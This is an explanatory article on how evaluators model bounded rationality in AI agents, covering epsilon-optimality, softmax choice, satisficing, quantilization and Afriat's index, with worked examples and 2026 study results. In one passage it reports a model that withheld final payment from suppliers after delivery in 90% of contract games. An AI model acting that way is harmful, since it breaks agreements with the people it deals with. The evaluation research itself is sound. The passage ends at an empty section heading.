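# Comparing models of bounded rationality in AI agent evaluations

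## What an evaluator must assume about an imperfect agent

Bounded rationality is decision-making that falls short of the best choice because the decision-maker lacks knowledge, time or computing power. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to challenge economic theories in which people weigh every option and pick the best. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have since developed precise models of bounded rationality, which differ in how the decision-maker goes wrong.

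Models of bounded rationality now matter to people who test AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by running code, buying things or bargaining. Agents make many poor choices. An evaluator usually wants to infer from a record of these choices how capable the agent is, what its goals are, or what will happen when it meets other agents. Each of these inferences requires an assumption about the agent's errors.

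Suppose an agent told to book a cheap flight pays $400 for a seat when an equally convenient one cost $300. The purchase alone is consistent with four explanations. The agent may be bad at comparing prices. It may compare prices well but favour a certain airline. It may book the cheaper seat nine times in ten and have been unlucky this time, because the underlying language model picks its words partly at random. Or it may have taken the first acceptable flight without opening the second page of results.

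### Ability and preference

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. The $300 seat might have a utility of 8 and the $400 seat a utility of 6. When the rules of a game set this number, it is usually called a payoff. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "take the cheapest direct flight, and if there is none, the cheapest with one stop". A policy can also be random, with a probability for each action. An evaluator sees actions sampled from the policy and has to guess the agent's utilities from them.

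Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the difficulty by splitting a policy into two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function is the machine-learning name for utility attached to situations and actions. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner may ignore the reward function and simply output the observed policy. The flight agent might therefore have a preference for cheap seats and be very bad at finding them, or have a preference for expensive seats and be fairly good at finding them.

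Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior makes its goals harder to infer. Among the simplest explanations of any policy are an agent that wants nothing and just behaves that way, an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward for doing exactly what it does, and an agent that perfectly minimizes the opposite reward. All three take little more description than the policy itself, whereas a believable account of an agent's goals and biases takes a lot more. For any believable account, there is also another about as complex in which the goals have the opposite sign. Watching the agent for longer does not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

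An evaluator usually sets the score and tells the agent to maximize it, which fixes the reward function by assumption and leaves only the planner to infer. This assumption fails if the agent is pursuing something else. On inferring goals from behaviour instead, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that "the error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He reasoned that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour will only reproduce it, mistakes included, so a system must know which parts were mistakes to do better.

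Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last one. They fitted two models to the same choices, day by day. The first assumed that she made the best choice apart from some random noise, and after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The second allowed that she might give too much weight to immediate costs, as procrastinators do, and it never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

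Data other than choices can sometimes replace an assumption about noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) agree that choices alone cannot reveal preferences without an assumption about how the noise behaves. But they show that response times can replace that assumption if the times meet a fairly simple condition. The evaluator must still defend that condition, but data can provide evidence for or against it.

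### Sampling temperature

Language models add a source of error that people do not have in the same form. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and then draws one at random. The sampling temperature T controls how random the draw is:

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / T)

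Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models a choice of this kind in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In their introductory example, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, portfolio B has 12% and 20%, and the model must reply with one letter. If the score for "B" is one point higher than for "A" and every other token has zero probability, the model picks B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking B approaches 100%, but the model ranks the portfolios the same way at every temperature.

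Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard model in economics, in which a chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the scores are some multiple k of the model's utilities, only the ratio k/T affects the choices. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling how sharply the model distinguishes good options from bad ones, and someone who sees only the choices cannot tell which has changed. The equivalence is exact for a one-token answer. But an agent that writes several pages of reasoning before it chooses samples thousands of tokens, and a change in temperature affects all of them.

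An evaluator can check whether an agent's mistakes come from random sampling by rerunning the task at temperature 0. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this check on a hard subset of its problems. Claude-4.5-Sonnet got none right at temperature 1 and 3% right at temperature 0, while OSS-120B got 3% at both, so sampling randomness did not explain the failures. The check is becoming harder to run, however. The study could not include GPT-5.2 or Gemini-2.5-Pro in it because they offered no temperature control. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. For many current agents, the evaluator therefore has to repeat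 the task at the provider's chosen temperature and count how often the mistakes recur.

Counting can also mislead, because inconsistency need not be noise around one set of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items. One task asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. The model gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking with independent noise on each item produces that pattern. They could rule out a single noisy ranking in nearly every case across models and tasks, even after controlling for wording and the order of the options. A mixture of several consistent rankings was often better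 at predicting choices that they had not used for fitting. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The upper figure is rough because their fitting method became less reliable at five rankings, but the Gemma result is a reason not to assume that every model has several rankings.

### Stopping early and running out

An agent can perform poorly because it stopped too soon or because the test cut it off, and *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) has examples of both. In its main experiment, each agent could use up to 5 million tokens, and 21 of the 60 runs hit that limit before the agent had submitted its work. When the researchers lifted the limit, some agents improved substantially and others did not. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had not needed more tokens, since it often declared the task complete early in the run.

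Agents also stop with resources to spare on long projects. The two research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) could check their remaining tokens, computing time and hours at any moment, and both finished with more than half of their token budget unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The log is consistent with two explanations. The agent may have settled for what it had, or it may have been poorly calibrated. The paper gives the second explanation, saying that the agents learned from human data and have little sense of how much they can do in a few hours.

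A fixed token budget affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared how long 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks take a human with the fewest tokens any observed agent needed to solve each one. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens. A budget that is generous for short tasks will therefore cause failures on long ones, and an evaluator who attributes those failures to a lack of skill will underestimate what the agent can do.

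### Other players

When an agent interacts with others, its best choice can depend on what they do. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other players do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best response to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is the best response either way, because it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect in the Nash equilibrium, even though both would get more if they both cooperated.

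An evaluator who infers from steady defection that an agent understands the game and cares only about its own payoff must assume that the agent chose to defect. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) describes a case where this assumption was wrong. Seven models played 15 rounds of this game, with a cap of 1,024 tokens on each answer. Kimi K2 Thinking often used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded these empty answers as defections, and they made up 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. Cooperation across all models appeared to decline to 76%, but among real answers it stayed between 89% and 95%.

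In a sealed-bid auction from the same study, the software replaced missing bids with half of the item's value, which happens to be the equilibrium bid. It did so for 89% of Kimi K2's bids, so a model that had mostly failed to answer appeared to be an excellent strategist. The study's first version reported some of these artefacts as findings, which were withdrawn after the transcripts were checked.

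The high cooperation rate is not obviously a mistake either, because whether an action counts as an error depends on which game the agent thinks it is playing. A single round favours defection, and so does a series with a known last round, but these players did not know when the game would end. Cooperating for as long as the other side does can then be an equilibrium.

### Four models and one average

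Now take the simplest case, with no other players and no missing data. An agent chooses many times from the same ten options, worth 10, 9, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. Picking at random would earn 5 on average and always picking the best would earn 10. The agent averages about 7.75. Four models of bounded rationality could describe it:

- Epsilon-optimality: the agent's expected payoff is within a fixed amount, epsilon, of the best available.
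- Softmax choice, or quantal response in games: the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(lambda × utility), where a larger lambda means more precise choice.
- Satisficing: the agent accepts an option that reaches its aspiration level, without looking for the best.
- Quantilization: the agent samples from the best fraction q of a base distribution, which gives the probabilities of its actions before any optimization.

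With lambda at 0.36, the softmax weights, exp(0.36 × utility), add up to 101.8 over the ten options. Multiplying each weight by its option's worth and adding the products gives 790.2, so the average worth of a softmax choice is 790.2 ÷ 101.8, or 7.76.

Suppose a satisficing agent inspects the options in random order and takes the first one worth at least 6. Four options qualify, and each is equally likely to be found first, so the average value is (10 + 9 + 6 + 6) ÷ 4 = 7.75. Now suppose a quantilizing agent has a uniform base distribution, with a 10% chance for every option, and q is 0.4. It picks with equal probability from the best 40%, which are the same four options, so its average is also 7.75.

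| Worth of option | Softmax weight | Softmax, lambda = 0.36 | Satisficer, aspiration level 6 | Quantilizer, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.60 | 36.0% | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 25.53 | 25.1% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 (two options, each) | 8.67 | 8.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 (two options, each) | 6.05 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.22 | 4.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 2.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
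| Average score | | 7.76 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

Epsilon-optimality with epsilon = 2.25 permits all three, because it requires only an expected payoff of at least 10 − 2.25 = 7.75. It also permits an agent that picks the best option whenever it finishes but runs out of tokens in 9 of 40 runs. If the test scores those runs as zero, this agent also averages 31 ÷ 40 × 10 = 7.75, so an evaluator cannot identify the model from one average score.

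Researchers sometimes switch between models of bounded rationality as if they were equivalent. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) defines epsilon as the gap in value above which an agent always prefers the better of two options, and estimates it at about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3. It then converts these estimates to softmax precision using lambda = 1/epsilon, which gives about 6.7 and 4.5. But a softmax chooser with that lambda picks the better option only 73% of the time when the gap equals epsilon and 88% of the time when the gap is twice as large, whereas the original definition allows no mistakes at any gap above epsilon.

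## Epsilon-optimality: mistakes of limited cost

An epsilon-optimal policy earns, on average, within epsilon of the best available payoff. An epsilon-equilibrium extends this condition to every player in a game: no player can gain more than epsilon by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. For every player and every alternative strategy,

payoff of current strategy ≥ payoff of alternative strategy − epsilon

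At epsilon = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium.

### Average loss and worst action

Because the condition applies to an average, it allows rare, large mistakes. An agent can choose an action worth L less than the best option with a probability of up to epsilon ÷ L. With epsilon at 0.1, an agent could pick the worthless option, which is worth 10 less than the best, once in every 100 choices, as long as it picked the best option the other 99 times.

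A stricter version, which game theorists call well-supported, requires every action the agent ever plays to be within epsilon of the best. At epsilon = 2.25, it allows only the options worth 10 and 9, so the agent must average at least 9. The satisficing agent that accepts anything worth 6 or more qualifies only if epsilon is at least 4. A softmax chooser gives every option some probability, so it qualifies only if epsilon is at least 10, the gap between the best and worst options.

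The difference between the two versions can help an evaluator narrow down the cause of a loss. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) proves that a Nash equilibrium of one game is an epsilon-equilibrium of any other game whose payoffs differ by at most epsilon/2. Conversely, any epsilon-equilibrium in strategies without randomness is a Nash equilibrium of some game whose payoffs are within epsilon/2 of the original. An agent that steadily loses a little may therefore be playing perfectly for payoffs slightly different from those the evaluator specified.

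With random strategies, the reverse can fail. In their counterexample, a player has two actions with payoffs of 2 and 1 and picks the worse one with probability epsilon. The average loss is epsilon, but when epsilon is small, no change of epsilon/2 in the payoffs would make the worse action worth playing. Slightly different goals therefore cannot explain a rare mistake that causes a large loss.

### Fifteen rounds of cooperation

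The economist Roy Radner made epsilon-equilibrium a model of imperfect players in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), which studies a market where a few firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. A cartel can keep prices high by holding output down, but exact optimizers who know when the market will end cannot sustain one. Each would exceed its agreed output in the last period, so none has a reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start. Radner showed that firms satisfied with coming close to their best response can sustain a cartel for any given length of time, if the market lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. If there are many firms relative to the market's lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

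The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives the same result in a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 15 rounds, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. If neither deviates, both earn 15 × 3 = 45. A player who defects first earns 5 in that round and 1 in every later round:

| First defection | Total payoff | Gain over 45 |
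|---|---|---|
| Round 15 | 47 | 2 |
| Round 14 | 45 | 0 |
| Round 13 | 43 | −2 |
| Round 1 | 19 | −26 |

The best deviation gains 2, or 2/15 ≈ 0.13 per round, so cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium once epsilon reaches that level. Longer games require less tolerance for error to sustain cooperation. The threshold would be 0.4 in a 5-round game and 0.02 in a 100-round game.

Averaging over the whole game hides when the loss occurs. A player who cooperates in round 15, the last round, gives up 2 of the 5 points still available. If players instead average over the rounds that remain, the gain from a planned last-round defection grows from 2/15 at the start to 1/2 with four rounds left and 2 in the final round. Discounting future payoffs has a similar effect. At a discount of 10% per round, a gain of 2 in the last round is worth 0.46 at the start. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose measuring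 each loss at the moment when the player could first have done better. An evaluator who scores an agent over a long task faces the same choice, since a serious error near the end may barely change the average.

Some language-model agents do take the last-round gain. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents played customers who negotiated and carried out contracts with suppliers. GPT-5.6-Sol earned the most against cooperative suppliers. It also defected unilaterally in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after the supplier had delivered everything.

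### Exploitability and regret

An agent's exploitability is how much more an opponent gains by responding as well as possible to the agent's strategy than it would gain in equilibrium play. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponent's best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points per round. Equilibrium play would give both sides an average of 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

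In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, two strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium if their exploitabilities add up to no more than epsilon. Finding the best response is hard, and testing against a fixed opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a cleverer opponent might gain more. The contracting experiments included an opponent that defected immediately, and the agents retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. They were therefore hard to exploit in the most obvious way, but an opponent that adapted to each agent could have found other weaknesses. Outside zero-sum games, the opponent's best response may not hurt the agent at all.

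Regret is how much more an agent would have earned over a series of rounds by repeating the best single action every round. Measuring it does not require a search for the best opponent. With the ten options, whose values never change, average regret equals the loss from suboptimal choice, which is 2.25 for an agent that averages 7.75. When conditions change from round to round, an agent can have low regret without knowing in advance which action will turn out best. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players' average regrets total at most epsilon, their strategies averaged over the rounds form an epsilon-equilibrium.

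Regret can mislead when opponents react, because the usual calculation holds their moves fixed. Two players who cooperate for all 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma each have a regret of 2 per round, since defecting against 15 cooperative moves would have earned 75 instead of 45. But the other player would have retaliated, so the best deviation would have gained only 2 points in total. An agent that always defects against a retaliating player has a regret of zero, because no single action would have done better against the moves the opponent actually made. It earns 19 but could have earned 47 by waiting until the last round to defect.

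*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park et al., 2024) turns regret into a training objective for language models. The paper proves that as two of the objective's settings grow without limit, the objective approaches a function of the model's regret on the worst possible sequence of losses. Training on it would therefore target a worst-case bound instead of performance on a typical sequence. The guarantee holds only in the limit, which no real training run reaches.

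### Afriat's efficiency index

To compute any of these scores, an evaluator must assign a payoff to every outcome. In the early 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index that needs only choices and prices. Suppose an agent has $12 a day to spend on coffee and tea. On Monday, coffee costs $1 and tea $2, and the agent buys 2 coffees and 5 teas. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it buys 5 coffees and 2 teas. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost $9, leaving $3 for more coffee or tea. No fixed utility function for which more is better can explain both choices.

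If the analyst counts a rejected bundle as affordable only when it costs less than 75% of what the agent spent, neither rejection reveals a preference, and the contradiction disappears. Afriat's index is the largest fraction of the budget at which the choices look consistent, in this case 0.75. A score of 0.95 means that some utility function exists for which the agent preferred every bundle it chose to any bundle more than 5% cheaper. The index is therefore a kind of epsilon-optimality, with the loss measured as a share of the budget and the utility function unspecified.

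The first application to a language model was *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5-Turbo divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each series 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. In two variations, they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or offered 11 allocations to choose from instead of a free choice. Neither change should matter much to a consistent chooser.

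| Type of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original format, but rewording the prices removed much of that advantage. People's scores also fell, but by less. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on familiar phrases such as "50-50 split" when a task looks unfamiliar.

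An agent can get a high score by following a crude rule. One that always spends 50 points on each good would score a perfect 1, because this happens to maximize the product of the two quantities. The utility functions that the researchers fitted to GPT-3.5's choices in the original format imply that it instead shifted spending towards the cheaper good. An evaluator who reports only the index would miss this difference.

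Among newer models, mainly the small ones were still sensitive to format. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran the risk and sharing tasks on four of them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both tasks, and offering 21 fixed options instead of a free choice barely changed their scores. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994 when making one decision at a time. With all 25 decisions in a single prompt, Qwen's score for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739, and Llama's for sharing fell from 0.968 to 0.756. A repository from LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, lists scores from a perfect 1 for GPT-4.5 down to a range of 0.15 to 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also scored 1, which is a good reason to check whether a model with a perfect score is following a crude rule.

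Results conflict on whether role-playing affects how consistent models' choices are. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave models various occupations and demographic traits and found no significant effect. But Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites an experiment in which roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" made choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject matter, and recommends using the tests as diagnostics instead of as evidence of a stable utility function.

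Consistency tests from 2026 have mostly looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, instead of using budgets. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the one they picked. More capable models had fewer cycles. In Buchanan and Foster's test of portfolio choices, the share of triples without a cycle ranged from 95.7% for Qwen 3 8B to 100% for Llama 3.1 70B and the OpenAI models. Counting cycles measures how often a model contradicts itself, whereas Afriat's index measures how much the contradictions cost, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

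Andrews proposes using the amount by which Afriat's index falls below 1 both to evaluate models and as a training penalty, since neither use requires labeled answers. He also describes a flaw in the index. Suppose Tuesday's bundle had cost exactly $12 at Monday's prices. Shrinking the budget even slightly would then remove Monday's evidence and with it the contradiction, so the index would be 1 no matter how much money the agent wasted on Tuesday. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability 1, if the agent spends its whole budget and decides each round separately. An alternative is a money-pump index, which measures how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the agent's contradictions. It detects every inconsistency but can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which makes it awkward to use as a training penalty.

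Andrews also warns that a perfectly consistent agent may have terrible goals. An agent that reliably spent its whole budget on something harmful would score 1.

### What a bound can support

Epsilon-optimality specifies which behaviours are permitted, but not how likely each one is. With epsilon at 2/15 per round, the 15-round game has an epsilon-equilibrium in which both players always cooperate and another in which both always defect, since mutual defection is already a Nash equilibrium. Each player earns 45 in the first and 15 in the second. An evaluator needs another assumption to determine which is more likely.

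Epsilon is also in payoff units, so multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies epsilon by ten. Dividing by the range of possible payoffs corrects for this scaling, but it makes the result depend on options the agent never chooses. On the original menu, a loss of 2.25 is 22.5% of the range. If the menu gains an eleventh option worth −1,000, which the agent always avoids, the same loss is 0.2% of the range.

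Any behavior qualifies if epsilon is large enough. Choosing at random among the ten options qualifies at an epsilon of 5, and every policy qualifies at 10. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every pair of moves is an epsilon-equilibrium at 2. In some games, a small epsilon leaves no equilibrium without random play. Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, find that in the 11–20 game, where players request sums of money, epsilon must reach 8 shekels before such an equilibrium exists.

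These are serious defects in a model meant to predict behaviour, but a safety argument must cover everything the agent might do, including behaviour that is unlikely under a fitted model. If the average loss is at most 2.25, the agent picks the worthless option at most 22.5% of the time, whatever process produces its choices. The softmax chooser with the same average loss picks it only 1% of the time, far below the bound, but the agent that runs out of tokens in 9 of 40 runs, and scores zero each time, fails exactly 22.5% of the time. An evaluator who had assumed softmax errors would have underestimated that agent's failure rate by a factor of more than 20. Mailath and colleagues make a similar case for using epsilon-equilibrium when an analyst is unsure of the payoffs, because the set of epsilon-equilibria, though wide, includes every Nash equilibrium of the real game.

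Such an argument is only as strong as the evidence for epsilon. If the worst option is worth −1,000, picking it instead of the best loses 1,010, so an average loss of at most 2.25 limits the probability of that choice to about 1 in 450. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would have to show that the average loss is below about 0.001. After a thousand runs without a disaster, the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so the average loss could still be 3. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million such runs, under the same conditions as real use. For the worst actions, it may be easier to enforce the strict version by removing the agent's access to any action whose loss exceeds epsilon. The evaluator then needs to know which actions those are, but not how often the agent would have chosen them.

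## Softmax choice and quantal response equilibrium

Softmax choice gives every option a probability, which a bound on the average loss cannot do:

probability of option i = exp(lambda × utility of i) ÷ sum over all options j of exp(lambda × utility of j)

At lambda = 0 every option is equally likely, and as lambda grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The probabilities depend on utility only through the differences between options. At the lambda of 0.36 used for the ten-option menu, each extra point of utility multiplies an option's odds by exp(0.36), or 1.43, so mistakes that lose more utility are rarer.

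The idea comes from psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) recounts that the answers were partly random when the difference was small. Economists replaced brightness and loudness with payoffs. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour use the same formula and call it Boltzmann-rational choice.

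### Noise added to utility

Adding a random shock to each utility and picking the highest total, as in the model that Buchanan and Foster matched to token sampling, produces softmax exactly if the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, divided by lambda. For this distribution, the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). With u for utility, the derivation has three steps:

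1. Fix the draw for option i at x. Option i looks better than option j if j's draw is below x + lambda × (u_i − u_j). The probability of that is exp(−e^(−x) × e^(−lambda × (u_i − u_j))).
2. The draws are independent, so multiply these probabilities over all the other options, and then by the density of x itself, which is e^(−x) × exp(−e^(−x)). The product is e^(−x) × exp(−S × e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^(−lambda × (u_i − u_j)) over all options j, including i.
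3. Integrate over every possible x. The result is 1/S, which is the softmax formula.

Draws from this distribution have a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the standard deviation of the shocks is about 1.28 ÷ lambda. When lambda is 0.36, that is about 3.6 points, which is large on a menu that runs from 0 to 10. Normally distributed shocks would give a slightly different formula, called probit.

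A shock may be an error in judging an option's utility. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the shock could equally represent something the agent cares about but the analyst left out. A good softmax fit therefore does not show whether the agent that bought the $400 seat made a mistake or preferred that seat.

### A cost for information

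Softmax also describes an agent that makes no errors of judgement but has to pay for precision. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, take this version from work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun. The agent starts from a base distribution, which gives option i the probability p_i, and moves to new probabilities f_i that maximize

expected utility − (1 ÷ lambda) × sum over all options i of f_i × log(f_i ÷ p_i)

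The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the agent keeps its base distribution, and it rises as the agent concentrates on options that were unlikely at the start. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each f_i to zero while keeping the total probability at 1. This gives log(f_i ÷ p_i) = lambda × u_i + a constant, and therefore

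f_i = p_i × exp(lambda × u_i) ÷ sum over all options j of p_j × exp(lambda × u_j)

If the base distribution is uniform, the p terms cancel and the ordinary formula returns.

On the ten-option menu, with a uniform base distribution and lambda at 0.36, a softmax agent earns 7.76 on average, or 6.4 after an information penalty of about 1.3. Always picking the best option earns 10, but the penalty of 6.4 leaves 3.6, which is less than the 5 that random choice earns with no penalty. Softmax has the smallest penalty of any choice rule with the same average payoff. Choosing evenly among the best four options earns almost the same average before the penalty, but its penalty is about 2.5.

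An evaluator who assumes the wrong base distribution will misjudge the agent's precision. Suppose the best option is obscure, with a base probability of 1%, and the other nine have 11% each. An agent with a lambda of 0.36 then picks the best option 5% of the time instead of 36%, and its average falls to 6.68. An evaluator who assumed a uniform base distribution would fit a lambda of about 0.2.

The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the weighted formula in 2015 for a person who must give up some payoff to learn what the options are worth. In their model, the base distribution is how often the person picks each option on average across all the situations that might arise. The model derives this distribution from the person's prior beliefs and the payoff given up per unit of information.

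### Duplicate options

The best-known objection to softmax, which goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960, is that duplicating an option raises the total probability of choosing it. If the menu listed the worthless option 100 times instead of once, the softmax agent would pick one of the copies 50% of the time instead of 1%, and its average would drop from 7.76 to 3.94, even though the agent and the available outcomes are the same. This happens because each copy gets its own independent noise, and with 100 separate draws one of them is likely to be large. The problem matters in practice for agents that write code or send messages, because they can do almost anything in many equivalent ways, and the prediction then depends on how the analyst counts them.

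One remedy is to let similar options share some of their noise, as in the nested logit model, which sorts options into groups. Another is to split the base probability among the copies. If each of the 100 copies gets a hundredth of the original 10%, the agent again picks the worthless option 1% of the time. Both remedies require the analyst to decide which options are copies. Matějka and McKay's model does not require this for exact copies, because a person who knows that two options are identical gains nothing by telling them apart.

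### Choices that lead to further choices

On a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes two versions of softmax for this case. One values an action as if every later choice will be the best one, and the other allows for the agent's own later mistakes. Suppose an agent with a lambda of 0.36 can take a safe 8 or open the ten-option menu. If it expects to choose perfectly from the menu, it values the menu at 10 and opens it 67% of the time. If it allows for its own errors, it values the menu at 7.76 and opens it 48% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs to know which version applies before calling the safe choice a mistake.

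### Estimating lambda

The usual way to estimate lambda is maximum likelihood. For a given lambda, the formula gives the probability of each observed choice, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record. The estimate is the lambda that makes this product largest. When the agent always chooses from the same menu and the base distribution is uniform, this is the lambda at which the predicted average equals the observed average. A softmax agent that averages 7.75 therefore gets an estimate of 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.04 after 100 choices.

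Fitting softmax to the satisficing and quantilizing agents also gives a lambda of 0.36, since they have the same average. The fitting procedure returns a lambda whether or not the agent uses softmax. The individual choices are more informative. Softmax with a lambda of 0.36 puts 22% of the probability on options worth 5 or less, so it would avoid them all in a run of 20 choices less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who saw such a run would have good reason to drop the softmax model.

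Lambda also has units, such as "per point" or "per dollar", because the exponent, lambda × utility, must be a pure number. If the evaluator rescored the menu on a scale from 0 to 100, the same choices would give a lambda of 0.036. If both lambda and the rewards are unknown, the evaluator can infer only their product from the choices.

Rescoring does not change the agent's decision problem, but raising the stakes does. If the options became ten times as valuable and lambda stayed at 0.36, the agent would pick the best one 97% of the time instead of 36%. People do not seem to behave like this. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred and choices became no less noisy. A power rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to its payoff raised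 to a fixed power, fitted better. Multiplying all payoffs by ten does not change the power rule's predictions, but adding a constant to them does. The opposite is true of softmax. Many studies avoid the issue by fitting a new lambda for every version of a game, but a lambda fitted this way is of little use for predicting behavior in the next version.

Pooling different agents causes another problem. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that when agents with different lambdas choose between the same two options, a single lambda fitted to all their choices is lower than their average. Suppose half the agents have a lambda of 1 and half have 5, for an average of 3:

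| Difference in payoff between the two options | Lambda fitted to the pooled choices |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.14 |

When one option is much better, the precise agents almost never choose the other, so nearly all the mistakes come from the imprecise agents and the estimate approaches their lambda. With more than two options, the estimate is usually biased downward, but not always. In about 8,000 simulated games, Golman found that the pooled estimate was too low 93% of the time and averaged 85% of the true mean.

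Very different populations can also produce the same pooled estimate. In an experiment from 1972, people chose the better of two actions 90% of the time when it paid 1 point more, which implies a lambda of 2.2 if they were all alike. Golman shows that the same 90% could come from a population in which half the people have a lambda of about 1.4 and the others almost never err. With payoffs a hundredth as large, the pooled estimate for that mixed population could be 108. The same problem is likely when runs from several models are combined, or runs from prompts that affect a model's precision. Fitting each model or prompt separately avoids it if there are enough data.

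### Quantal response equilibrium

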